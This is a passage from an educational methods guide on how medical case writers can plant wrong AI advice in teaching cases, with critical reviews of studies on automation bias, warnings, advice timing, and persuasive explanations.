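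Missing advice may do more harm in medicine than it did in the process-control simulation. When an aid stops giving diagnoses, its user has a reason to take over, but when prescribing software fails to show an alert, it looks the same as when there is nothing to warn about. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported that, with the prompts, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

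Each learner experiences a tool's first failure only once, so measuring how learners respond to it takes many of them. If 60 students each meet a single planted error and 12 follow it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. Planting ten errors per student would produce ten times as many data points, but most would come from students who might already be suspicious.

### How many errors turn the session into a hunt

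In the simulated space capsule experiment, students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. This is the best evidence that one error changes how people handle the next. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives an earlier account of the experiment. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses, but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure.

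How often the advice is wrong also matters, because people miss a smaller share of targets but raise more false alarms when targets are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern in data labelling. In one of its studies, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets, and wrongly flagged more than half of the other items when 90% were. If learners treat wrong recommendations as targets, a session in which half the advice is wrong will make them look better at catching errors, and worse at accepting sound advice, than they would be with a mostly reliable tool.

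A high error rate can also make distrust the correct response. According to research summarized in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with an aid than without it when its reliability drops below roughly 70–75%. The suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment were 70% correct, at the bottom of that range. A student who stops consulting a tool that is wrong half the time is right to do so, so an instructor who wants to see how students use a good tool needs one that is usually right.

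However, several errors in a session do not always put people on guard. The radiologists went on to misjudge most of the 12 images with wrong suggestions. Sánchez also describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians trained in AI literacy could consult a language model on six vignettes. The group whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of the six vignettes still reasoned less accurately than the other group. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper on measuring complacency, cites earlier research in which people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than people working without it.

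The most likely explanation is that an error makes people wary only if they notice it. In the space-capsule simulation, a wrong repair left a red alarm on the screen. A mammogram gives no such signal, so a radiologist can follow a wrong suggestion without learning anything about the tool. Case writers should therefore count the errors that learners will probably notice. Recommending amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy is easy to recognize as a mistake afterwards and might make a whole class wary, while a subtle error of reasoning may pass unnoticed and leave their trust intact. If a session needs both, the subtle error should come first.

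### Correct cases first, then a constrained random order

At a realistic error rate, many learners would never see a mistake. At the 3.4% rate that reviewers found in the African primary-care tool, about half of 20-case sessions would contain no wrong advice. Almost every author therefore has to raise the rate, but the order of the cases can limit the harm this does.

Opening with correct cases gives learners a reason to trust the tool. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites earlier work by the same researchers in which both good and bad first impressions of a system affected how much people relied on it. The opening run probably doesn't need to be long, because in the space-capsule experiment 20 correct diagnoses produced no more deference than five. The students had also seen the aid work correctly in a practice trial, so the shorter run gave them slightly more than five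 good experiences.

A fixed order puts the first error at the same point for everyone, so learners are easy to compare. However, if several groups take the session over a week, the error's position soon becomes known. A fixed order also ties each vignette to one position, so the case author cannot tell whether learners missed an error because it was hard or because they were tired.

Full randomization can put errors too early in the session. With two errors in ten cases, more than half of learners would meet an error within the first three cases, before they had any reason to trust the tool. The solution is to randomize the order but keep errors out of the opening cases. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute did this in their experiments on warnings, where none of the ten errors could appear in the first ten of 60 trials, to stop participants from forming a bad first impression of the AI.

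### What a warning changes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether people follow an AI's wrong advice less often when told that it makes mistakes. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI label appeared above each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong for ten of them, all of the same kind, with a 60/40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

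In the first experiment, one group of Spanish university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 adults recruited online, replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that received the warning but no AI advice.

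| Experiment | What participants read | Errors on the affected samples with AI advice | Errors on similar samples after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
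| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% (no advice) | 6% |

The figures for the second experiment are averages across its two versions of the task, one in which the AI's errors were false positives and one in which they were false negatives.

In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the group told that 20% of recommendations were wrong did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the assisted trials. It did not differ significantly from the group told that 80% were correct. Stating an error rate may well help, but the experiment did not establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that emphasizing the risk of error protects people better than emphasizing accuracy.

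The effect of the general warning is even less certain. It nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on, although the task and the message were the same. After the AI was turned off, warned people no longer made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while unwarned people still did. But the warned and unwarned groups still did not differ significantly from each other.

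Two results from the first experiment suggest that knowing about errors is not enough to avoid them. Participants who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated the AI's error rate at 22.3%, closer to the true 16.7% than the other two groups' estimates, yet they followed its mistakes most often. The warnings also had no significant effect on how participants later classified ambiguous samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Participants who had seen the AI's biased labels tended to repeat the bias in new cases.

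Warnings did not make people reject good advice, at least in the first experiment, where errors on the other samples were about the same in all three groups. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of those samples were easy and people rarely got them wrong, whereas distrusting sound advice would harm a medical student much more on a difficult case.

These were short online tasks that involved no clinicians and required no medical knowledge, so the percentages will not transfer to trainees. Researchers can still tell participants that the tool makes mistakes and study automation bias, because a one-line warning does not stop people from following wrong advice. The space-capsule students were also told that their aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check it, but some followed its wrong diagnosis anyway. Instructors should therefore not expect a warning slide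 alone to teach trainees to catch wrong advice.

Planted errors can also teach learners to make the same errors. In the third experiment, unwarned people who had used the AI kept making its mistake in 24% of similar samples after it was turned off, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Students who accept a wrong recommendation in a teaching case may later follow it on the ward, believing it is correct, unless someone corrects them.

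### Cover stories that hide the error and tasks that announce it

A cover story can be truthful without revealing the planted error. "This tool is usually right but can make mistakes, and you are responsible for the prescription" describes most clinical AI fairly but doesn't tell the student that the advice in case six is wrong. Researchers sometimes give participants false information. For example, Reichenbach and colleagues told all participants that the session would last five half-hour blocks, although it lasted one or four, so that nobody could anticipate the end. Presenting invented suggestions as the output of a real product goes further still, and researchers have to settle the questions of consent and deception it raises before the session.

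In an open detection task, learners are told that the AI may be wrong. Waldock and colleagues set a task like this with GPT-3.5, asking final-year students to decide whether each answer was correct. A student in the amoxicillin case, by contrast, only has to decide what to prescribe and may never think about the AI's accuracy.

Learners are told to look for wrong advice in the open task but not in the unannounced case. A student who misses a drug interaction in the unannounced case but finds a similar one in the open task probably has the knowledge and didn't use it. A student who misses both may need to learn the pharmacology first. An instructor can make this comparison in one session with little extra work, as long as the unannounced case comes first, because after the open task students will know that the tool makes mistakes.

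Telling learners that the exercise is about spotting AI mistakes also distorts the results, because it invites suspicion of correct advice. Many of Waldock's students failed to recognize the correct GPT-3.5 answers, though some of them probably lacked the knowledge to do so.

### A mix for each use

The numbers below are starting points. No study has compared different mixes of right and wrong advice in clinical teaching cases.

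| Use | Cases and order | What learners hear |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a group | Five to eight sound cases, then one planted error, then stop | The tool is usually right but can be wrong |
| Teaching | Four sound cases and one unannounced error, then disclosure, then six more cases of which two or three contain errors | The same at first. After the disclosure, that some of the remaining advice is wrong |
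| Examining an individual | 24 short cases, six with errors, in random order after three sound ones | Some of the advice will be wrong, without saying how much |

When measuring a group, the space-capsule experiment gives good evidence for planting only one error per participant and weaker evidence for an error-free opening run of five. Varying the length of that run between five and eight is a judgment call, meant to keep participants from telling others where the error falls. Researchers who cannot recruit enough people to use one error each could plant several, but they should report the first one separately.

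For teaching, the case for disclosing the first error early is that students who saw the aid fail checked more carefully afterwards, and that people can go on repeating an AI's mistakes after it is removed. Both findings come from students or online volunteers working on artificial tasks. The high share of errors in the second half is a judgment. It gives students more practice in a short session, and it should distort their view of real tools less because they know it is an exercise.

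The mix of correct and wrong advice in the examination is mostly a matter of judgment. With six errors in 24 cases, the tool is correct 75% of the time, which is at the upper end of the range below which an aid may be worse than none. Telling every candidate to expect errors is fairer, since some would otherwise hear about them from earlier candidates. The examination therefore measures whether candidates can check advice when they know they should, not whether they would do so unprompted. The wrong-advice cases need their own pass mark, because a candidate who accepted all the tool's advice would still get 18 of the 24 cases right.

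## Deciding when the advice appears and how it is explained

The case author has to decide when the advice appears and whether the tool explains it. A student might see the tool recommend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the woman on methotrexate before thinking about the infection, or might choose an antibiotic first and then see that the tool recommends a different one. The tool might give only the name of the drug or add a paragraph of reasons. These choices can change the test even when the planted error and the run of sound cases before it are the same. The evidence on explanations is much stronger than the evidence on timing.

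### Before or after the learner answers

In an advice-first case, the advice is on the screen from the start. In an answer-first case, the learner commits to a decision, sees the advice, and can then revise. Answer-first seems safer because a learner who already has an answer can compare the advice with it. A learner who reads the advice first may interpret the findings to fit it, which psychologists call anchoring.

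*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders for skin diagnosis. In the study, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanoma, while 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students named the disease in photographs of 34 common conditions. Each participant saw 12 images. The AI was right on exactly ten of them for every lay person, and on about 9.5 on average for the physicians and students.

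Each participant was randomly assigned to one of two orders and one of four kinds of AI output. The answer-first groups diagnosed each image alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. The advice-first groups diagnosed each image with the AI's help, then reconsidered after the software hid the advice. Everyone made two decisions per image, so extra thinking time could not explain a difference between the orders.

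Final decisions were about equally accurate whether or not the AI's advice came first. The difference was half a percentage point among lay people and two points among physicians, and neither was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues classed participants as fully deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. Showing the AI's advice first raised the share of fully deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in those who read explanations written by a language model.

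The statistical evidence that order affected physicians is weaker than lead author Orson Xu suggested in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, where he said the effect was visible even among them. None of the differences in deference between the two orders was significant after Xu and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point rise amounts to three or four physicians. The abstract of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, which Stanford lists, states only that showing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

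The measure of deference is also a poor fit for the physicians' task. Without AI, they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI completely would still get two difficult images wrong about 78% of the time, and so could be counted as deferential. This low accuracy also weakens the study's finding that wrong advice barely affected physicians, since they had little accuracy to lose. The comparison with medical students is more useful for trainees. On the same task, the share of fully deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

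The study is therefore only weak evidence that the order matters. Answering first may also have a drawback. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis, but barely helped those who had. If that holds for AI advice, cases in which learners answer first would make them look less willing to accept good advice than they are on the ward.

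### What an explanation adds

The most informative experiment on explanations is in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In it, 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan chose medicines for patients in 15 short scenarios, making 3,855 decisions in total. Each scenario had five options, one of them correct, and came from a bank of 817 questions used in Chinese medical education and licensing examinations. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, had answered 73.4% of the whole bank correctly. The students averaged 61.7% in a separate test before the experiment.

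The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half of the students saw only the AI's recommendation, and half also saw its reasoning. Within each half, some students saw a single drug and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities. For example, for a man with a previous heart attack and abnormal blood fats, the AI gave probabilities of 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. The AI's explanation compared his results with target values to justify giving atorvastatin priority.

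In every group, before seeing the advice, students divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then predicted how concentrated their points would be after they had seen the advice. Next, they saw the advice and divided the points again. Comparing the two divisions shows partial changes of mind that a single choice would miss, such as when a student keeps the right drug in first place but moves 30 points away from it.

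Khanna and colleagues paid students in a way that rewarded them for reporting their true confidence. Each time students divided 100 points among the possible answers, they earned 2 yuan minus a penalty that grew with the square of the distance from the correct answer. A student who thinks drug B has a 70% chance of being right and drug A 30% would earn 1.58 yuan on average by reporting exactly that, but 1.40 by putting all 100 points on B. More accurate answers also increased the researchers' donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, so that students' mistakes would affect someone else.

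The table gives the average number of points, out of 100, that students put on the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| Format of the advice | AI right, no explanation | AI right, with explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0 | 95.6 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Two options with probabilities | 85.7 | 91.7 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| Both formats together | 87.4 | 93.7 | 14.3 | 9.4 |

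Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised the overall average by 3.3 points. As in Skitka's cockpit experiment, a reader who saw only the average would miss the loss when the AI was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues expected probabilities to protect students by signalling doubt, but explaining wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points when the advice included probabilities and by 3.1 points when it did not. They suggest that a convincing explanation makes an uncertain signal seem confident. However, the difference between 6.6 and 3.1 is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also did better against wrong advice than students who saw a single recommendation, both with explanations (11.6 against 7.3) and without them (18.2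 against 10.4). The experiment therefore gives little reason to hide the AI's uncertainty, and more reason to doubt that showing a percentage will cancel out a persuasive explanation.

### Why answering first did not protect the students

The most worrying results came from students who began with the right answer. When the AI then gave them wrong advice, they ended with an average of only 35.7 points on the correct drug if the advice had no explanation, and 21.3 if it did. Committing to an answer first had not stopped them from giving it up. They might have done even worse if they had seen the advice first, but the experiment had no such group.

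Correct advice also worked well after students had committed to an answer. Those who started with the wrong answer ended with 74.6 points on the right drug when the advice had no explanation and 88.4 when it had one. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that late suggestions barely help, at least for exam questions with five fixed options.

Some of the movement towards wrong advice was reasonable. Suppose a student puts 60 points on the correct drug and 10 on each of the others, and knows that the AI is right 73.4% of the time. If the AI recommends one of the wrong drugs, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, gives about 55 points to the AI's choice and 30 to her own. She has applied the formula correctly but now favours the wrong drug, because a fairly reliable source was wrong this time. In a clinical case, she could do better by checking the record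 or a reference.

### What the model of persuasiveness claims

Khanna and colleagues explain the extra harm with a small addition to Bayes' rule. In their model, a reader multiplies the weight of the AI's recommendation by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway that reader. If λ is zero, the multiplier is 1 and the explanation has no effect. If the multiplier is 2, the student in the example puts about 71 points on the AI's wrong choice and 19 on the right drug.

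The model centers on the claim that a language model's explanations are, on average, as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. A human adviser who is unsure often hesitates or hedges, which helps the listener decide how much to trust the advice. If a language model writes just as fluently whether it is right or wrong, readers who treat fluency as a sign of accuracy will give its mistakes too much weight.

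Khanna and colleagues used each student's points before and after the advice to calculate how accurate the student would have to believe the AI was to justify the change. When the AI was wrong, students behaved on average as if it was 75.8% accurate without explanations and 79.2% accurate with them. When it was right, the figures were 83.9% and 88.2%. Students therefore gave wrong advice less weight than right advice, but explanations raised the weight of both. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong.

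These results fit the model but do not prove it. The model assumes that right and wrong explanations are equally persuasive, and the calculation treats explanations as if they contained no useful information. But a correct explanation can remind a student of a real fact about a drug, and a student who moves towards the AI's answer for that reason has learned something. The fall in accuracy under wrong advice does not depend on the model and is the result that matters most to a case author.

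An exploratory analysis by Khanna and colleagues suggests that explanations hurt students most when they were often right at first but unsure of themselves. These students lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong, from 22.4 to 10.0. Less accurate but confident students gained 14.9 points when it was right. The groups were small and formed after the fact, but instructors could use the debriefing to ask whether anyone gave up a correct answer because the tool sounded more certain.

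Khanna and colleagues also estimate the dollar value of explaining AI advice, but their figures are unreliable. They estimate that explaining all advice would be worth $1.82 billion a year globally, and explaining it only to less competent physicians $2.59 billion, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error. By their own formula, a gain of 3.3 percentage points would be worth about $180 billion, a hundred times the printed $1.82 billion. The larger problem is that they treat students' results on examination questions as if they were diagnoses of real patients.

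### Other kinds of explanation

The skin-diagnosis study suggests that written explanations persuade more than pictures. The table shows how the AI changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
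| Reasons written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

When the AI was wrong, only the written reasons did significantly more damage than the bare diagnosis. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Physicians gained most from the bare diagnosis and least from written reasons, but that difference was not significant.

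*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a biased AI model by showing that it relies on the wrong part of an image. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from vignettes that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with heatmaps lowered it by 9.1. This difference was not significant, so the heatmaps did not reliably help clinicians notice the bias.

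Explanations can still help specialists. In the 2025 eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

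In a study published in April 2026, Spitzer and colleagues found that explanations helped radiologists. They gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 published cases with scans and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planting errors.

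Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points with a single diagnosis and 2.5 points with a ranked list, but neither gain was statistically significant. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the step-by-step argument, 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis, and 63% to 80% with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch errors.

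That conclusion holds when the step-by-step format is compared with the ranked list but not with the single diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with or without the step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases with the step-by-step argument and 75% with the single diagnosis, while the first item on the ranked list was correct in 65%. Some of the step-by-step format's advantage therefore came from better advice. The advantage persisted after adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

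The findings conflict less than they seem to. A reader can use an explanation to catch an error only if the explanation contains the faulty step and the reader knows enough to recognize it. Radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience can often spot a misreading of a scan in a step-by-step explanation. Medical students have less knowledge to check the explanation against. If the explanation leaves out the decisive fact, even an expert may find no false statement in it.

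### Two forms of the methotrexate case

A case in which the AI gives only a wrong label tests different skills from one in which it gives a fluent argument for the wrong answer, even though the patient, the record and the wrong drug are the same in both.

| | Bare label | Fluent argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool displays | "Recommended: trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole." | "Recommended: trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The patient has had pain on urination for three days, with no fever or back pain to suggest a kidney infection. The culture grew *E. coli* that is sensitive to this drug. Her kidney function is normal, so she does not need a reduced dose, and she has no sulfonamide allergy." |
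| What the learner must do | Work out which checks the prescription needs, and open the medication list without a prompt | Notice that every reason is true and that none of them concerns her other medicines |
| What a failure may mean | The learner did not check, or did not know about the interaction | The same, or the learner checked the tool's reasons instead of the patient's record |

Wrong advice is probably harder to catch when it comes with a fluent explanation, because a conscientious student can confirm every stated reason, feel that she has been careful, and never open the medication list. Advice without an explanation doesn't give her that reassurance.

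Xu and colleagues gave a language model a diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis in a few short points based on the image. Case authors can use the same method to write the argument. The model seldom invented signs and more often overinterpreted ambiguous ones. For example, it supported a wrong label of melanoma on a harmless mole by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. The method suits methotrexate well, but the author must check that the text contains no false statement and does not mention methotrexate. If the text claims that a low weekly dose makes the interaction unimportant, the case is still useful, but it tests whether students believe a false claim about a drug they have been told to think about.

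The tool must explain its sound advice in the same style, and at about the same length, as its wrong advice. In the radiology study, the step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words and the single diagnoses averaged 63. If only the wrong recommendations in a session came with long arguments, students could learn to distrust long explanations without learning any pharmacology.

No student can take both forms of the same case, because the first would give away the second. The instructor can randomly give each form to half of the class and compare how many students prescribe the wrong drug. This is enough for a teaching discussion but rarely for research. With 30 students in each half, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points could easily be chance, and Khanna and colleagues found an average effect of only 4.9 points on wrong advice.

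The order of advice can depend on the purpose of the session. To estimate how learners will behave with a particular tool, the case should show the advice at the same point as that tool does. For teaching, having students answer before they see the advice is the better default, even though the evidence that it reduces deference is weak. It records each student's initial answer, so a student who chose cefalexin and then switched can see what she gave up because of the tool's argument. It also prompts students to think about the case before reading the advice. The real software may never do this, so at least one case in the session should show the advice first.

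## Choosing a comparison that shows what caused the mistakes

Suppose half a class prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the woman on methotrexate after the AI tool recommends it. The instructor cannot tell from that figure alone whether the tool caused the mistakes. Some students would have chosen the drug anyway, and others might have taken the same bad suggestion from a consultant. To separate these explanations, the instructor needs to know what similar students do with no advice and what they do when a consultant gives the same advice.

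| Comparison | What the learners get | What it means if learners do worse with the wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | The same case, record and reference | The advice caused mistakes that they would not have made alone |
| Correct advice | The tool recommends cefalexin | The tool's error had a cost, which includes the help they would have had from good advice |
| The same wrong advice from a human | Identical text under a doctor's name | They gave the tool more weight than they gave that doctor |
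| The learner's own first answer | The case before the advice appears | The advice probably changed particular learners' minds |

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how much the choice matters, because the same students worked with correct alerts, with faulty alerts and with none. They missed 8.3% of the dangerous medicines with correct alerts, 49.1% with none and 77.8% with faulty ones. Of the 69.5-point gap between faulty and correct alerts, 40.8 points were lost help, the benefit that correct alerts would have given. The other 28.7 points were active harm, mistakes that students would not have made without the software. For the safe medicines that students wrongly left out, nearly all of the gap was active harm (56.9 of 59.0 points). Comparing faulty alerts only with correct ones would have shown two gaps of similar size, but not that their causes differed.

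When a class is too small to split, each learner's own first answer, given before seeing the advice, can serve as the comparison. However, committing to an answer may change how a learner treats the advice, and people sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice. A group that answers twice without advice would show how often people change their minds on their own.

### Errors in three cases out of six

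Qazi, Ali and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's advice in the randomized trial of 44 physicians that Sánchez describes. Their aim, set out in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), was to measure automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. They ran the trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint that later appeared in *NEJM AI*.

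All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional resources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half worked on the same cases, but the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six. The researchers meant the errors to be subtle and clinically significant but identifiable by trained doctors, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public record.

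About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

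The main outcome, the reasoning score, was probably a narrower measure than its name suggests. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely one, and suggested up to three next steps. The April 2025 registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave at most two points for the most likely diagnosis. By August 2025, after the last participant had finished, the record reproduced by the website Syfrah (2025) gave up to 18 points for it and much less for everything else. The team may still have chosen the new weights before the trial began.

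A perfect answer under the later rubric was worth 30 points, assuming each of the three diagnoses could earn one point for itself, one for its supporting findings and one for its opposing findings. On that assumption, the top diagnosis made up 60% of the possible score, compared with less than a tenth under the April version. It would account for about three-quarters of the raw gap between the groups, or 8.6 of 11.6 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that the planted errors led physicians to wrong diagnoses, but weaker evidence that they damaged the rest of the reasoning.

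### From 14 points to 28

The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the three sound cases, the gap on the flawed cases was 28 points. Physicians who saw the errors would then have scored around 57% on the flawed cases, compared with around 85% for the control group.

The loss was probably even larger for physicians who read the bad advice, because planted errors cannot mislead someone who never opens the recommendations. If 30% of physicians never opened them, the other 70% would have had to lose an average of about 40 points per flawed case to produce an overall average loss of 28.

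These figures assume that the planted errors didn't affect scores on the sound cases, which might be wrong in either direction. A physician who spotted an error might have dismissed good advice in the next case, so some of the loss would have come from the sound cases. Another might have become more careful and done better on the sound cases, which would mean the loss on the flawed cases was more than 28 points. Scores varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7). This would happen if the errors greatly lowered scores on some cases and had no effect on others, but other patterns could produce the same spread.

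### Lost help or active harm

Both groups had AI advice, and the control group's advice was good. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the gap between them came from wrong advice making physicians do worse than they would have alone. In the trial record, the researchers nevertheless treat a larger gap as a sign of stronger automation bias.

The comparison is easy to get wrong, even for someone who knows the trial well. In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the trial's principal investigator, Qazi (2026), describes the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial had no unassisted group.

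Two other trials did include a group working without AI, and their results lead to very different conclusions. The Pakistani team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, randomly assigned trained physicians to work with or without a language model. The 58 who finished scored 71.4% with it and 42.6% without it. If physicians in the planted-error trial would also have scored about 43% alone, those given flawed advice still did better than they would have unaided, and they scored lower than the group given correct advice only because they got less help.

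*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the 2024 GPT-4 trial that Sánchez cites, found no significant benefit from the AI. Physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it. If 74% is the baseline, losing correct advice would account for about 11 of the 28 points, and harm from the wrong advice would account for the other 17.

Neither baseline can safely be applied to the planted-error trial, because the physicians differed and the cases and scoring may have too. Even the Pakistani group with good advice scored 13.5 points higher in that trial than in the earlier one. Still, active harm could account for none of the 28 points or for about 60% of them. Only a no-advice group working on the same cases could show which is right.

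The trial also cannot show whether the AI course protected anyone, because everyone took it. The earlier trial cannot show this either, because both of its groups had the training. Its 27.5-point adjusted gain came from access to the language model, although Qazi attributes it to "a structured AI literacy intervention" in a talk abstract. The team has since run a trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to test whether a prompt can reduce deference to the model.

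### Whether the source matters

Even a trial with a no-advice group would not answer one objection. Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, argue that wrong information harms reasoning whoever supplies it, so a fall in accuracy after bad AI advice may not be specific to AI. They also argue that the goal should be calibrated trust, meaning trust in proportion to a source's accuracy, rather than general suspicion.

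Trainees do follow doubtful advice from people. Beran, Altabbaa and Paolucci (2023), in *Observational Study of Conformity in Yet Another Medical Learning Environment*, paired 42 third-year medical students with 42 first-year residents to treat a simulated patient. About ten minutes into each case, a preceptor (a supervising doctor) came in, suggested a decision that was possible but not the best one for the patient's condition, and left. In one scenario, the preceptor suggested that a patient with a bowel infection had a urinary infection that had spread to the blood.

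Sixteen of the 42 pairs (38.1%) followed the preceptor. Beran and colleagues had expected more than 80%, based on their earlier studies, most of which looked at conformity to peers. In one of those, over 95% of learners reported at least one wrong vital sign after hearing other learners give wrong values, even though they had shown they could measure vital signs correctly. Trainees can be misled by people with no authority over them, though group pressure may affect them differently from a single piece of wrong information.

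The 38.1% figure comes from 16 of 42 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 53%. The learners had heard beforehand that pressure might affect their decisions, which may have put them on guard. The two people who coded the videos agreed only moderately, and one could not tell whether 12 participants had conformed. More importantly, every pair received a preceptor's suggestion, so some of the 16 might have made the same decision without it.

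The students' behaviour also shows that it is hard to isolate one person's influence. In every pair, the student ultimately did what the resident did. One student began to take off protective equipment on the preceptor's advice, but stopped after seeing that the resident had kept theirs on. An instructor who uses a human adviser as a comparison should therefore have students work alone, or the resident's authority will affect their decisions as well as the preceptor's.

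### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared the two sources directly. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada, and gave each participant eight chest X-rays with a short vignette and a suggested diagnosis. Each participant saw six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones. Human experts had determined all of the advice, but half of the design attributed it to an AI system and half to an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the advice and then made their own diagnosis.

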